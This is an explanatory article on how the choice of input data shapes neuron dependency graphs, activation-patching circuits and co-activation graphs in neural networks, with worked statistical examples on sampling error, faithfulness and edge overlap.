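# How the choice of input data changes neuron dependency graphs

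## What a neuron dependency graph is and how input data enters it

In a neuron dependency graph, each node is a part of a trained neural network, and an edge between two nodes means that the activity of one depends on the activity of the other. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, draw these graphs because a network's weights describe it exactly, but nobody can read them. To draw a graph, they nearly always have to run the network on some inputs, and different inputs can yield different graphs of the same network.

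A neuron computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies the activations of the neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Transformers, the networks used in current language models, alternate blocks of such neurons (MLPs) with attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Each head and MLP block adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. In neuron dependency graphs of language models, the nodes are usually whole heads and MLP blocks rather than single neurons.

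### Three kinds of edge

*Neuron Dependency Graphs* (Hu and Tian, 2022) reduces each neuron to two states, on and off, and draws an edge where one state approximately implies another. In its graph of a small image network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, neuron 31 is almost always on when neuron 28 is on. Neuron 31 may also be on when neuron 28 is off, so the implication holds in only one direction. The capitalised name Neuron Dependency Graph (NDG) refers only to this construction.

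A co-activation graph joins neurons whose activations rise and fall together over a set of inputs. Correlation gives the edges no direction, but it is calculated from the size of the activations, which is lost when each neuron is recorded only as on or off.

A causal edge means that changing one component changes what comes after it, which is a stronger claim than correlation. Suppose two neurons in the same layer both respond to vertical strokes. Activity in each implies activity in the other, and they correlate strongly, but overriding one does not change the other because no path runs between them. A neuron can also raise a later neuron's activation through one route and lower it through another, so that the two barely correlate although both routes are real.

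### Why the inputs matter when the weights stay fixed

Under the strictest definition of a causal edge, the choice of inputs would not affect the graph. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first changes the second under some setting of all the remaining variables. Such a setting nearly always exists. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) makes the same point about experiments on single neurons, which reveal a link to everything downstream and so only reproduce the architecture. To get an informative graph, a researcher has to ask which links have an effect when the network runs on the inputs of interest.

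For example, suppose neuron B computes $B = \max(0,\; A + C - 5)$ from neurons A and C. On inputs where C is always 0 and A ranges from 0 to 4, B is always 0. Changing A within that range does not affect B, the two do not correlate, and "A is on" does not imply "B is on". On inputs where C is always 5, B equals A, so all three kinds of edge run from A to B, even though the formula and its weights are the same.

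Bleher deliberately built such a case by setting the weights of a small network by hand so that it sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, with separate neurons for positive and negative x and for positive and negative y. He then constructed a causal graph from each quadrant's points separately. (His construction also records links from groups of neurons, which matter less here.) Each of the four graphs has ten edges, and no edge occurs in more than one of them, though all four have the same shape once the neurons are relabelled. The graph for a mixture of two quadrants is not simply the union of the two single-quadrant graphs. The example shows that changing the input data can replace every edge in the graph, but the network has only eight internal neurons and an artificial task, so it is weak evidence of how large such changes are in practice.

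### Activation patching

Most causal graphs of language models are built using activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measuring the change in output. Each clean input, which calls for the behaviour under study, is paired with a matched corrupted input that has the relevant cue removed or changed. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt could be "The book on the table" and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table". The output measure is then the model's raw score for "is" as the next word minus its raw score for "are".

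1. Run the model on the clean prompt. "Is" leads "are" by 3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component. "Are" now leads by 2, so the measure stands at −2.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but on one chosen edge, say from an early attention head to a later MLP block, deliver the head's saved output from the corrupted run. Leave every other edge alone.
4. Read off the measure. If the lead of "is" has dropped from 3 to 2, this edge's score on this pair is −1, a fifth of the full distance of 5 between the two prompts.
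5. Repeat for the other edges.

The two prompts have the same length and differ only in the subject's number, so an edge that carries only "this is a noun" or "something is on a table" scores about zero. This helps isolate the edges involved in agreement, but it also makes the result depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt had been "The pen on the table", the model would have favoured "is" in both runs and the experiment would have found no agreement edges. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the general rule that a positive result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and doesn't support any claim about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

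The direction of patching also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads each carry the subject's grammatical number and either one is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant when tested one at a time.

### From edge scores to a circuit

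One pair of sentences provides little evidence for a graph, so researchers average each edge's score over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages. The remaining subgraph is a circuit, a part of the network's computation selected because it reproduces the behaviour on the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the early language model that researchers usually test. Patching every edge on every pair is slow, so many studies use a faster estimate based on gradients.

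Averaging makes the sample matter. Here are invented score sizes for three edges on three pairs:

| Edge | book / books | key / keys | dog / dogs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

A rule that keeps two edges keeps A and B. If the sample had contained the "book" pair twice and no "dog" pair, B would have averaged 0.43 and C 0.63, so the circuit would have been A and C. Changes of less than 0.2 in the averages would have replaced one of the circuit's two edges. Small changes in the sample can add or remove any edge whose average is near the cutoff.

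### The population graph and the estimated graph

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery in the ordinary language of statistics. Write $S(e, x, x')$ for the score of edge $e$ on a clean input $x$ and its corrupted partner $x'$. The input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the population from which the analysed pairs are taken to come. The edge then has a population score, its average over that whole population, and an estimated score, its average over the $n$ pairs actually run:

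$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e,x,x')], \qquad \hat{S}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e,x_i,x'_i).$$

Applying the selection rule to the population scores gives the population graph, and applying it to the estimated scores gives the estimated graph, which is the only one anyone sees. The same distinction applies to the other kinds of edge. A finite sample gives an estimate of the share of the population on which an implication holds, or of the value a correlation has in the population.

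A population graph is defined for a particular input distribution and method, so it is not "the network's true graph". An estimated graph depends on the model, the input distribution, the method and the sample. Two estimated graphs of the same model can therefore differ because of the input distribution, the method or the sample.

Sampling error is the gap between $\hat{S}_e$ and $\mu_e$. If an edge's scores have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across independently drawn inputs, the typical gap with $n$ inputs is $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many inputs halve it. Suppose two edges on either side of the cutoff have population scores of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. (Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean in GPT-2 small, even with exact patching.) If the two edges' scores vary independently, a sample of 100 inputs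 ranks them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 10,000 inputs that falls to about 0.2%, and it keeps falling toward zero as inputs are added, unless the population scores are exactly tied.

A change of distribution replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with another population, such as one with rarer nouns or a different sentence pattern, and this may change the population scores. Using more inputs from each population brings each estimated graph closer to its own population graph, so any difference between the two population graphs remains and becomes easier to see.

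A change of method alters the score or the selection rule, and the resulting disagreement between graphs can also persist however many inputs are used. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) drew clean prompts from the same distribution but corrupted them in different ways. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name, for which earlier researchers had mapped a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Zhang and Nanda measured output probability and averaged over 500 prompts. They found three of the four heads in one class of that circuit when they swapped one name for another, and two when they added random noise to the name. In a class of two heads that detect repeated words, they found neither by swapping names and one by adding noise. They suspect that noise pushes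 the model into states that never occur on real text.

The corrupted input is hard to classify in this scheme. It is an input, so one could treat a new way of making it as a new distribution over pairs. Méloux and colleagues count it as part of the method because the researcher chooses it to define what the experiment measures. That convention is more useful here.

A researcher who replaces 100 prompts with 100 worded differently changes the distribution and also draws a new sample, so either could explain a difference between the two graphs. To attribute the difference to wording, the researcher needs to know how much the graphs would differ between two samples of 100 prompts worded in the same way. Studies that omit this comparison are hard to interpret.

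### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with the rest of the network patched, reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean inputs and deliver corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit. If $m$ is the output measure in that run, $b$ the full model's value on clean inputs and $b'$ its value on corrupted ones, then

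$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output between corrupted and clean input, divided by the full model's change. In the "book" example $b$ is 3 and $b'$ is −2, so a circuit that brings the measure to 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/5, or 0.9. A circuit with no edges scores 0 and the whole network scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and score at least 0.85.

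Faithfulness scores from different papers are usually not comparable, because definitions and patching details vary. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller et al., 2025), also uses a ratio that equals 1 when circuit and model match. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) instead uses the expected distance between the outputs of circuit and model over the task's data distribution, so lower is better. This definition makes faithfulness explicitly a population quantity, which researchers estimate from a sample and which can change with the inputs, just as the edges can. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the measurement, such as how the patching is done, often change the score considerably.

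### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The standard measure for comparing the edges of two graphs is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have 120 distinct edges between them, so their index is 80/120, or 0.67, even though each shares 80% of its edges with the other. A difference in size also limits the index, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely inside one of 200 scores only 0.5.

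Chance overlap is small. If two circuits each consist of $k$ edges picked at random from $E$, they share about $k^2/E$ edges, and the index comes to about

$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E - k}.$$

Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share a little over one edge on average, giving an overlap index of 0.003. Almost any two real circuits will overlap more than that, so exceeding chance is a weak test. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small and often found edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15, presumably because some edges are useful for nearly every task. An index of 0.15 between two circuits for the same task would therefore be far above chance but no higher than the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

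### Same edges, same behaviour

Structural stability is the extent to which the same edges reappear when the inputs or the method change, and the Jaccard index measures it. Two different circuits are functionally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour on the inputs tested. Establishing this requires running the circuits, ideally each on the inputs used to find the other.

Neither property guarantees the other. In the earlier example, two heads both carry the subject's number. The selection rule may keep the route through the first head on one sample and the route through the second on another. The two circuits could then share few edges and still be equally faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of roughly this sort in real language models, with different edges but interchangeable function. Even unlimited data may not single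 out one of them, a problem known as non-identifiability.

High overlap can also hide a failure, because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally even though some matter more to the network's output. Hanna and colleagues found that, on subject–verb agreement, one gradient method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The methods that avoided this all gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Removing that edge from a good circuit of several hundred edges would barely lower the Jaccard index between the new circuit and the original.

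When two circuits partly overlap, the amount of overlap predicts little about how faithful each is on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a given capital with one for naming the category of a given thing (diamonds are gems). The circuits' nodes had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The index is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted both results.

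## Logical implications between neurons, extracted from training data

Hu and Tian of Iowa State University introduced the term "Neuron Dependency Graph" at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, but looser versions of the phrase are older. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), for example, contains a "sub-module dependency graph", whose edges came from disabling groups of neurons two at a time. The researchers disabled group X together with group Y, then X together with each of 50 random groups the same size as Y from Y's layer. They counted Y as significant only if disabling it reduced accuracy more than disabling any of the random groups did.

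Drawing a neuron dependency graph (NDG) doesn't require disabling any neurons. Hu and Tian ran trained networks on their training data and looked for neurons' on/off states that occurred together. They tested convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, and transformers, using datasets of images, ordinary text and program code. One of their graphs comes from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Another comes from DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model, trained on AllNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. In all these settings, the implications they extracted from the training set also held well on the test set.

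### From activations to implications

Any graph of this kind depends on the set of inputs and on a cutoff $t_A$ for each neuron A, above which the neuron counts as on. For a pair of neurons A and B, every input falls into one of four groups: both on, only A on, only B on, or both off. If no input falls into "only A on", then "A is on" implies "B is on" for these inputs. An implication also follows if any of the other three groups is empty, so an edge can start or end at a neuron being off.

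Real neurons rarely leave a group completely empty, so the implications are approximate. The exception rate of "A on implies B on" is

$$r(A \Rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with A on and B off}}{\text{number of inputs with A on}}.$$

The other choice is a tolerance, the largest exception rate at which one still draws the edge.

Input data can affect the cutoffs as well as the counts. If a neuron's activations are never negative, zero is a natural cutoff. Many neurons in transformers have no such obvious cutoff, so a researcher might use the median activation over the dataset. The same activation could then count as on in one dataset and off in another. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025), which also turns neurons into true/false statements, looks for the best cutoff within each neuron's range of activations. Lowering neuron B's cutoff makes every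 implication that ends at "B on" easier to satisfy, even though the network has not changed.

### The odd/even graph

The graph for the network that classifies MNIST digits as odd or even includes the nodes "neuron 28 on", "neuron 31 on" and "neuron 26 off", along with the network's answer. "Even" and "not odd" share one node, presumably because each implies the other.

One edge runs from "even" to "neuron 26 off", meaning that neuron 26 is almost always off when the network answers "even". In logical terms, neuron 26 being off is a necessary condition for "even". The contrapositive is that the network answers "odd" when neuron 26 is on, so neuron 26 being on is a sufficient condition for "odd".

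The arrow from "even" to "neuron 26 off" runs against the order of computation. The network computes neuron 26 before the answer, so overwriting the answer with "even" could not switch neuron 26 off. An arrow in an NDG therefore shows which states occur together, and reading it as a cause requires separate evidence.

### Making the network predict another class

Hu and Tian looked for such evidence by changing activations inside the network. Suppose the aim is to make a digit classifier answer "2" on an image of some other digit. Their recipe is to activate the "necessary neurons of sufficient neurons" of class 2:

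1. Find the neurons that are sufficient for class 2, meaning that when one of them is on, the network almost always answers "2". Call one of them S.
2. Follow the edges out of "S on" to find the neurons that are almost always on when S is on. These are S's necessary neurons.
3. Switch those necessary neurons on and let the rest of the network run.

Using implications from the graph in this way, they succeeded in changing the network's answer to the intended class.

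This result doesn't follow from the logic of the graph. "S on" implies both "2" and "M on", but "M on" need not imply "2", because M may be on for several other digits too. The recipe probably works because it recreates much of the pattern that normally accompanies S. Switching on S alone would leave its necessary neurons off, a state that almost never occurs on the data, and later layers might not respond to that state as they do to an ordinary 2.

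The successful intervention is good evidence that the selected neurons together affect the answer. It is weaker evidence about any single edge, because a few of the activated neurons could produce most of the effect while the others contribute nothing.

Hu and Tian also claim that an NDG is a causal abstraction of its network, a simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way. They take the theory from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out the basic test for single neurons, which is a form of activation patching. The patched network's output should match the simpler model's output after the corresponding swap.

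The 2021 work applied such swaps to BERT, an early transformer language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took 1,000 examples that BERT labelled correctly and linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions. They then searched for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The simpler model counted as an abstraction of BERT on that set. So even in the theory behind NDGs, a claim of causal abstraction can be limited to particular inputs.

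### Four controls

Hu and Tian ran four more comparisons relevant to how much of an NDG comes from the network and how much from the inputs.

Implications that generalise to new data were found only in trained networks. An untrained network has the same architecture and can process the same images, so neither the architecture nor the regularities of the images are enough to produce such implications. The comparison also gives some reassurance that the method doesn't find them in just any network. That reassurance is only partial, because training can produce neurons that are always on or always off, which yield uninteresting implications.

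Trained networks still had dependencies when the inputs were random. Implications therefore don't require realistic data, and at least some of them must come from the trained weights. Of the four controls, this one departs furthest from the training distribution. It doesn't show that random inputs produce the same implications as realistic data, because an NDG from digits and an NDG from noise could both have many edges but share few of them.

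Noise can also create trivial implications. For example, a neuron might have a weight on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with weights that average 0.01 and have a typical size of 0.05. If every pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the weighted sum averages 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The neuron is then on for almost every noise image, so every other neuron "implies" it. On real digits, where most pixels are blank and the strokes vary, the same neuron could be on for some images and off for others. An edge's survival on random inputs would be more impressive if both its neurons were on for a fair share of those inputs, but not nearly all.

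Hu and Tian also found implications between two layers of one trained network, and these generalised to the test set. NDGs therefore don't only capture near-duplicate neurons within a layer. An implication between layers doesn't establish that the first neuron influences the second, since both may respond to the same input feature through separate paths.

When two independently trained networks process the same inputs, neurons in one imply neurons in the other, and these implications also generalise. No signal passes between the networks, so the implications cannot come from one neuron influencing another. They must come from the shared input and from both networks having learned to respond to it in related ways.

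### Implications that hold for no interesting reason

If neuron A never fires in the sample, "A on implies B on" has no exceptions for any neuron B, so it is vacuously true. If B fires on every input, the implication holds in the sample for every A and carries no information about A. Both cases depend on which inputs the researcher chose.

Bleher's hand-wired quadrant network has separate neurons for positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y. On points spread evenly over all four quadrants, the positive-x neuron being on doesn't imply that the positive-y neuron is on, since half of the points with positive x have negative y. On points from the upper-right quadrant alone, the implication has no exceptions, because both neurons are on for every point. The negative-x neuron never fires there, so it vacuously implies everything. An NDG built from that quadrant would have many perfect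 edges that are due more to the choice of quadrant than to the network.

Near-trivial implications are a bigger practical problem than strictly trivial ones, because many neurons in language models are silent most of the time. *N2G* (2023), which builds graphs of the words that make a neuron fire, reports its accuracy separately for words on which the neuron fires and words on which it doesn't. Without this split, always predicting that the neuron is silent would score nearly perfectly. Similarly, if B is off on 99% of inputs, "A on implies B off" will be about 99% accurate even when A has nothing to do with B, including on the test set.

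A sensible rule would compare the exceptions with the number one would expect if the two neurons were unrelated. Out of $N$ inputs, that number is

$$\text{expected exceptions} = \frac{(\text{inputs with A on}) \times (\text{inputs with B off})}{N}.$$

If B is always on, the expected number is zero, and finding no exceptions is no evidence of a relation.

### How many firings an edge needs

Even when neither neuron is stuck on or off, an implication without exceptions may rest on very few inputs. Suppose A fires on $n$ independently drawn inputs and B is on every time. If the exception rate in the population were $p$, the probability of seeing no exceptions would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

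$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Any larger exception rate would have produced at least one exception more than 95% of the time. A similar calculation covers the case of a single exception.

| Inputs on which A fires | Upper bound, no exceptions seen | Upper bound, one exception seen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If A fires 20 times and the implication holds every time, it could still have a true failure rate of one in eight. If A never fires, $n$ is zero and the upper bound is 100%, which is right for a vacuous implication. How often A fires is what matters, and the size of the dataset may be a poor guide to it. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a neuron that fires on 5% of them fires 3,000 times, while one that fires on one image in 3,000 fires only 20 times.

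These bounds apply to an edge chosen in advance. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, each with four groups that could be empty, so a search through all 19,800 groups will find some that are empty by chance. Co-activation graphs have the same problem.

### An implication and its contrapositive

In ordinary logic "A on implies B on" and "B off implies A off" are the same statement. Approximate implications lose this equivalence. Here are invented counts for 10,000 inputs:

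| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A off | 4,910 | 4,990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

"A on implies B on" and "B off implies A off" have the same exceptions, the 10 inputs with A on and B off. Those 10 are 10% of the 100 inputs where A is on, but only 0.2% of the 5,000 inputs where B is off. With a tolerance of 1%, a researcher who tests each direction separately would draw an edge for the second statement and omit the edge for the first.

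The contrapositive has a much lower exception rate mainly because A is nearly always off. If A and B were unrelated, the expected number of exceptions to either statement would be 100 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 50, and both have a fifth of that. A rule that uses the ratio of actual to expected exceptions therefore treats an implication and its contrapositive alike, while a rule that uses the raw exception rate favours whichever direction starts from the more common state.

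Raw rates also depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a second dataset of 10,000 inputs contains ten times as many on which A fires, and B fires at the same rates as before when A is on and when A is off. "A on implies B on" still fails 10% of the time. But "B off implies A off" now fails on 100 of the roughly 4,640 inputs where B is off, about 2.2%, so its edge disappears at the 1% tolerance. This happens because A fires more often in the second dataset, even though neither neuron responds differently to any particular input.

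### What success on the test set establishes

The training and test sets of a benchmark like MNIST come from roughly the same distribution, so when implications extracted from one hold on the other, sampling error must be low for most of the edges, at least for those that fire often. Because a network's weights are fitted to its training images, its neurons might have behaved in an unusually orderly way on those images alone. Hu and Tian's test accuracy is evidence against this.

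The test set is a weak check on edges from neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fired 20 times in training would fire about three times on MNIST's 10,000 test images. If an edge from that neuron has a true exception rate of 10%, it has a 12% chance of showing no exceptions in the 20 training firings. If it shows none there, it has a 73% chance of showing none in the three test firings either. Average accuracy over all edges or all firings could be high even if many such edges were unreliable.

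The original test set cannot show how often an edge would fail on a different distribution. Suppose that A fires on handwritten zeros and sixes, and that "A on implies B on" fails on 0.1% of the zeros and 20% of the sixes. If 99% of A's firings come from zeros, the overall exception rate is about 0.3% in both the training and test sets, and testing more images from the same distribution would give the same rate. In a dataset where half of A's firings come from zeros and half from sixes, the rate is about 10%.

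Hu and Tian found that implications extracted from training images hold up on test images, and those extracted from training code hold up on test code. This shows that the method works in several settings, but not whether an edge survives a change of input distribution. Testing that would require extracting the edge from one distribution and counting its exceptions on another, with fresh inputs from the first distribution as a baseline. Hu and Tian's experiment with random inputs comes closest, but noise is a strange input for a digit classifier, and someone who wants to rely on an NDG would care more about digits in other handwriting or text on other subjects.

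### Work since 2022

No later study appears to have run that test, and there seems to be little direct follow-up. As of June 2024, the publication list *Yaojie Hu* in the computer science bibliography dblp included one later paper by the same pair, on source code, and no later paper with NDGs in its title. Theorists still cite the original work, for instance in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).

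The later paper *Neural Dependencies Emerging From Learning Massive Categories* (Feng, 2023) has a similar name but studies a numerical relation between a classifier's output scores, in which the score for one category depends on the scores for a few others. The relation involves no on/off states or implications.

The most closely related work is *BIRDNet* (2026), which uses a statistical test to extract implications from training data and then builds a new network from them. The implication graph determines which connections each hidden layer has. Units in the first layer represent implications between named input features, and deeper units relate those implications to one another. Hu and Tian extracted a graph from a trained network, whereas *BIRDNet* builds the graph into the network before training its weights, so changing the data used for extraction could change the network's connections.

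## Graphs of neurons that activate together

Unlike an NDG, most co-activation graphs reflect how strongly each neuron fires. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of networks that choose actions, weights each edge by the correlation between its two neurons' activations over a chosen set of inputs. It credits this kind of graph to Horta and colleagues (2021).

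### Building the graph

A researcher runs the network on $N$ inputs and lists every neuron's activation on each of them. If neuron A's list is $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with average $\bar a$, and neuron B's is $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with average $\bar b$, their Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The correlation between the activations of neurons A and B is 1 if B's activation is a rising straight-line function of A's, −1 if the line falls, and about 0 if the two have no linear relation. The researcher then draws an edge between every pair of neurons whose correlation is above a threshold in absolute value, such as 0.4.

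Papers differ in how they measure correlation between neurons. *Functional Network* (2022) uses Pearson correlations with a cutoff. It avoids partial correlation, which measures the relation between two neurons after adjusting for all the others, because this is hard to estimate for so many neurons. *DORA* (2022) includes Spearman correlation among its measures, which replaces activations with their ranks so that a few huge activations have less influence.

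Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, average each neuron's activations within each class and join the pairs of neurons with the most similar averages. They chose by trial to join 7.5% of pairs, which gives about 610 edges in their digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, plus any needed to keep the graph connected. A rule that joins a fixed share of pairs draws the same number of edges whether or not the neurons are related. On new inputs, an edge can also disappear just because other pairs have become more similar.

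### Three published graphs

Two of the 2025 constructions borrow the term "functional connectome" from brain research, where it means a map of which regions are active together. In *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) take the absolute Pearson correlation between every two neurons over the training set and apply no threshold. They rebuild this graph after each pass through the training data and stop training once the graph has settled. This rule did about as well as, or better than, stopping based on held-out data, particularly when training data were scarce.

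Wu and colleagues also added noise to the training images, but they trained 20 new networks at each noise level, so the networks' weights changed along with the inputs. One of their measures of change also wouldn't detect unstable edges. It sets aside a tree of the strongest connections, sorts the remaining edge weights and compares the sorted lists, which can be identical even if the weights belong to different pairs of neurons.

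He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, use changes in a similar graph to adjust how fast a network learns. They built the graph from 64, 256, 1,024 and 2,096 images in turn and judged each size by a composite of accuracy, generalisation and training time. This score was best at 1,024 images and worst at 2,096. More images should make the correlations more precise, so the score is weak evidence of whether the same edges would reappear.

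A graph can also be based on counts of neurons firing together. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, build theirs as follows:

1. For each class, average every neuron's activation over the class's training images and keep the 50 neurons with the highest averages.
2. For each pair among those 50, find the share of the class's images on which both neurons exceed their own averages for that class.
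3. Add up these shares over all classes to get the weight of the edge.

They built such a graph at 20 points during training and measured its modularity, which is high when more edges fall inside groups of neurons than expected in a random graph. In the second layer of a digit classifier, one version of modularity had a correlation of 0.77 with training accuracy. When they shuffled the labels and trained again, the correlation was 0.48. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so even 0.77 isn't strong evidence of a link between modularity and accuracy.

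The groups are also partly a result of the procedure itself, because it can only join neurons that are in the same class's top 50. Within that list, two unrelated neurons that each exceed their average activation on half the images will both do so on a quarter of them, which gives their edge a weight of 0.25. Mostafa and Mondal got similar results with 25 and 100 neurons per class, but they did not run a trained network on inputs from another source.

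### How the mix of inputs can create an edge

These studies leave open how much a co-activation graph would change on other inputs, but a short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the inputs belong to classes, and write $C$ for the class of an input. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two neurons into a part within classes and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,B \mid C)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid C],\, \mathbb{E}[B \mid C]\big).$$

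The within-class part measures whether the neurons vary together among inputs of the same class. The between-class part measures whether their class averages rise and fall together, and it depends on how common each class is.

Take a dataset of English text and program code. Neurons A and B are independent within each class and have a standard deviation of 1 there, but both average 2 higher on code. If code makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, the within-class covariance is 0 and the between-class covariance is $4p(1-p)$. Each neuron's total variance is $1 + 4p(1-p)$, so the correlation over the whole dataset is

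$$r = \frac{4p(1-p)}{1 + 4p(1-p)}.$$

| Share of code | Correlation | Edge at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no |
| 10% | 0.26 | no |
| 25% | 0.43 | yes |
| 50% | 0.50 | yes |
| 90% | 0.26 | no |
| 100% | 0 | no |

The edge exists only when code makes up between 21% and 79% of the dataset. These are population correlations, so collecting more text in the same proportions would not change this range.

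Mixing classes can also hide a relation. Suppose neurons A and B each have variance 1 within English and within code, and their correlation is 0.8 within each class, but on code A averages 2 higher than on English and B averages 2 lower. In an equal mix of the two, their covariance is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and each variance is 2. The overall correlation is −0.10, so the graph has no edge between A and B even though they are closely related within each class.

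*DORA* describes an image classifier whose output for "Siberian husky" was high on pictures with snowy backgrounds. A neuron that responds to snow would probably correlate with that output on ordinary photographs, but much less on pictures of huskies indoors.

### Signal and noise correlations

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction when they record from animals. They show the animal each of several stimuli many times. The signal correlation of two neurons is the correlation between their average responses to the different stimuli. The noise correlation is the correlation between their fluctuations around those averages when the stimulus stays the same. Two neurons that both prefer vertical bars have a high signal correlation even if their fluctuations are unrelated.

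Most trained networks give the same activations each time they process the same input, so they have no noise in this sense. The nearest equivalent is to treat a class of inputs as the stimulus and its members as the repetitions. In the example with text and code, A and B then have a signal correlation of 1 and a noise correlation of 0, and their overall correlation of 0.50 combines the two.

By this standard, some published graphs measure different things. Krug and colleagues use only class averages, so their edges represent signal correlations. Mostafa and Mondal weight their edges by firing within a class, which is closer to a noise correlation, although class averages determine which neurons the graph includes. Wu and colleagues compute Pearson correlations over a whole training set, which mixes both kinds.

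A researcher who wants to know which neurons respond to code needs the signal correlation, but should expect it to change with the share of code in the inputs. Splitting the inputs by class doesn't fully remove this dependence on the mix of inputs, because code is itself a mixture of programming languages, and correlations within code depend on the share of each language in the same way.

Neither kind of correlation establishes that one neuron influences the other. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) makes this point about models fitted to neural recordings. The connections these models infer often reflect input that two neurons share, and may not correspond to a synapse between them.

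### Sampling error

The correlations discussed so far are population values, which researchers have to estimate from a sample of inputs. They usually compute a confidence interval for a sample correlation $r$ with Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. If the activations are roughly normal and the $n$ inputs are independent, $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For a sample correlation of 0.5 and 100 inputs, $z$ is 0.549 and its 95% interval runs from 0.350 to 0.748, which converts back to a correlation between 0.34 and 0.63.

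The interval includes the threshold of 0.4, so 100 inputs are too few to tell reliably whether this edge belongs in the graph. An edge with a population correlation of 0.5 would have a measured correlation below the threshold in about 11% of such samples. Two researchers who each drew 100 inputs from the same population would disagree about whether to include it 19% of the time. With about 250 inputs, the interval around an estimate of 0.5 would no longer include 0.4.

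Testing every pair of neurons creates a different problem, because some unrelated neurons will correlate by chance. One MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which form 4.7 million pairs. Even if all the neurons were unrelated and their activations normally distributed, about 176 pairs would have correlations above 0.4 in absolute value on 100 inputs (Fisher's approximation gives about 140). With 200 inputs the expected number drops to about 0.02, so doubling the data solves the problem at this threshold, provided the assumptions hold.

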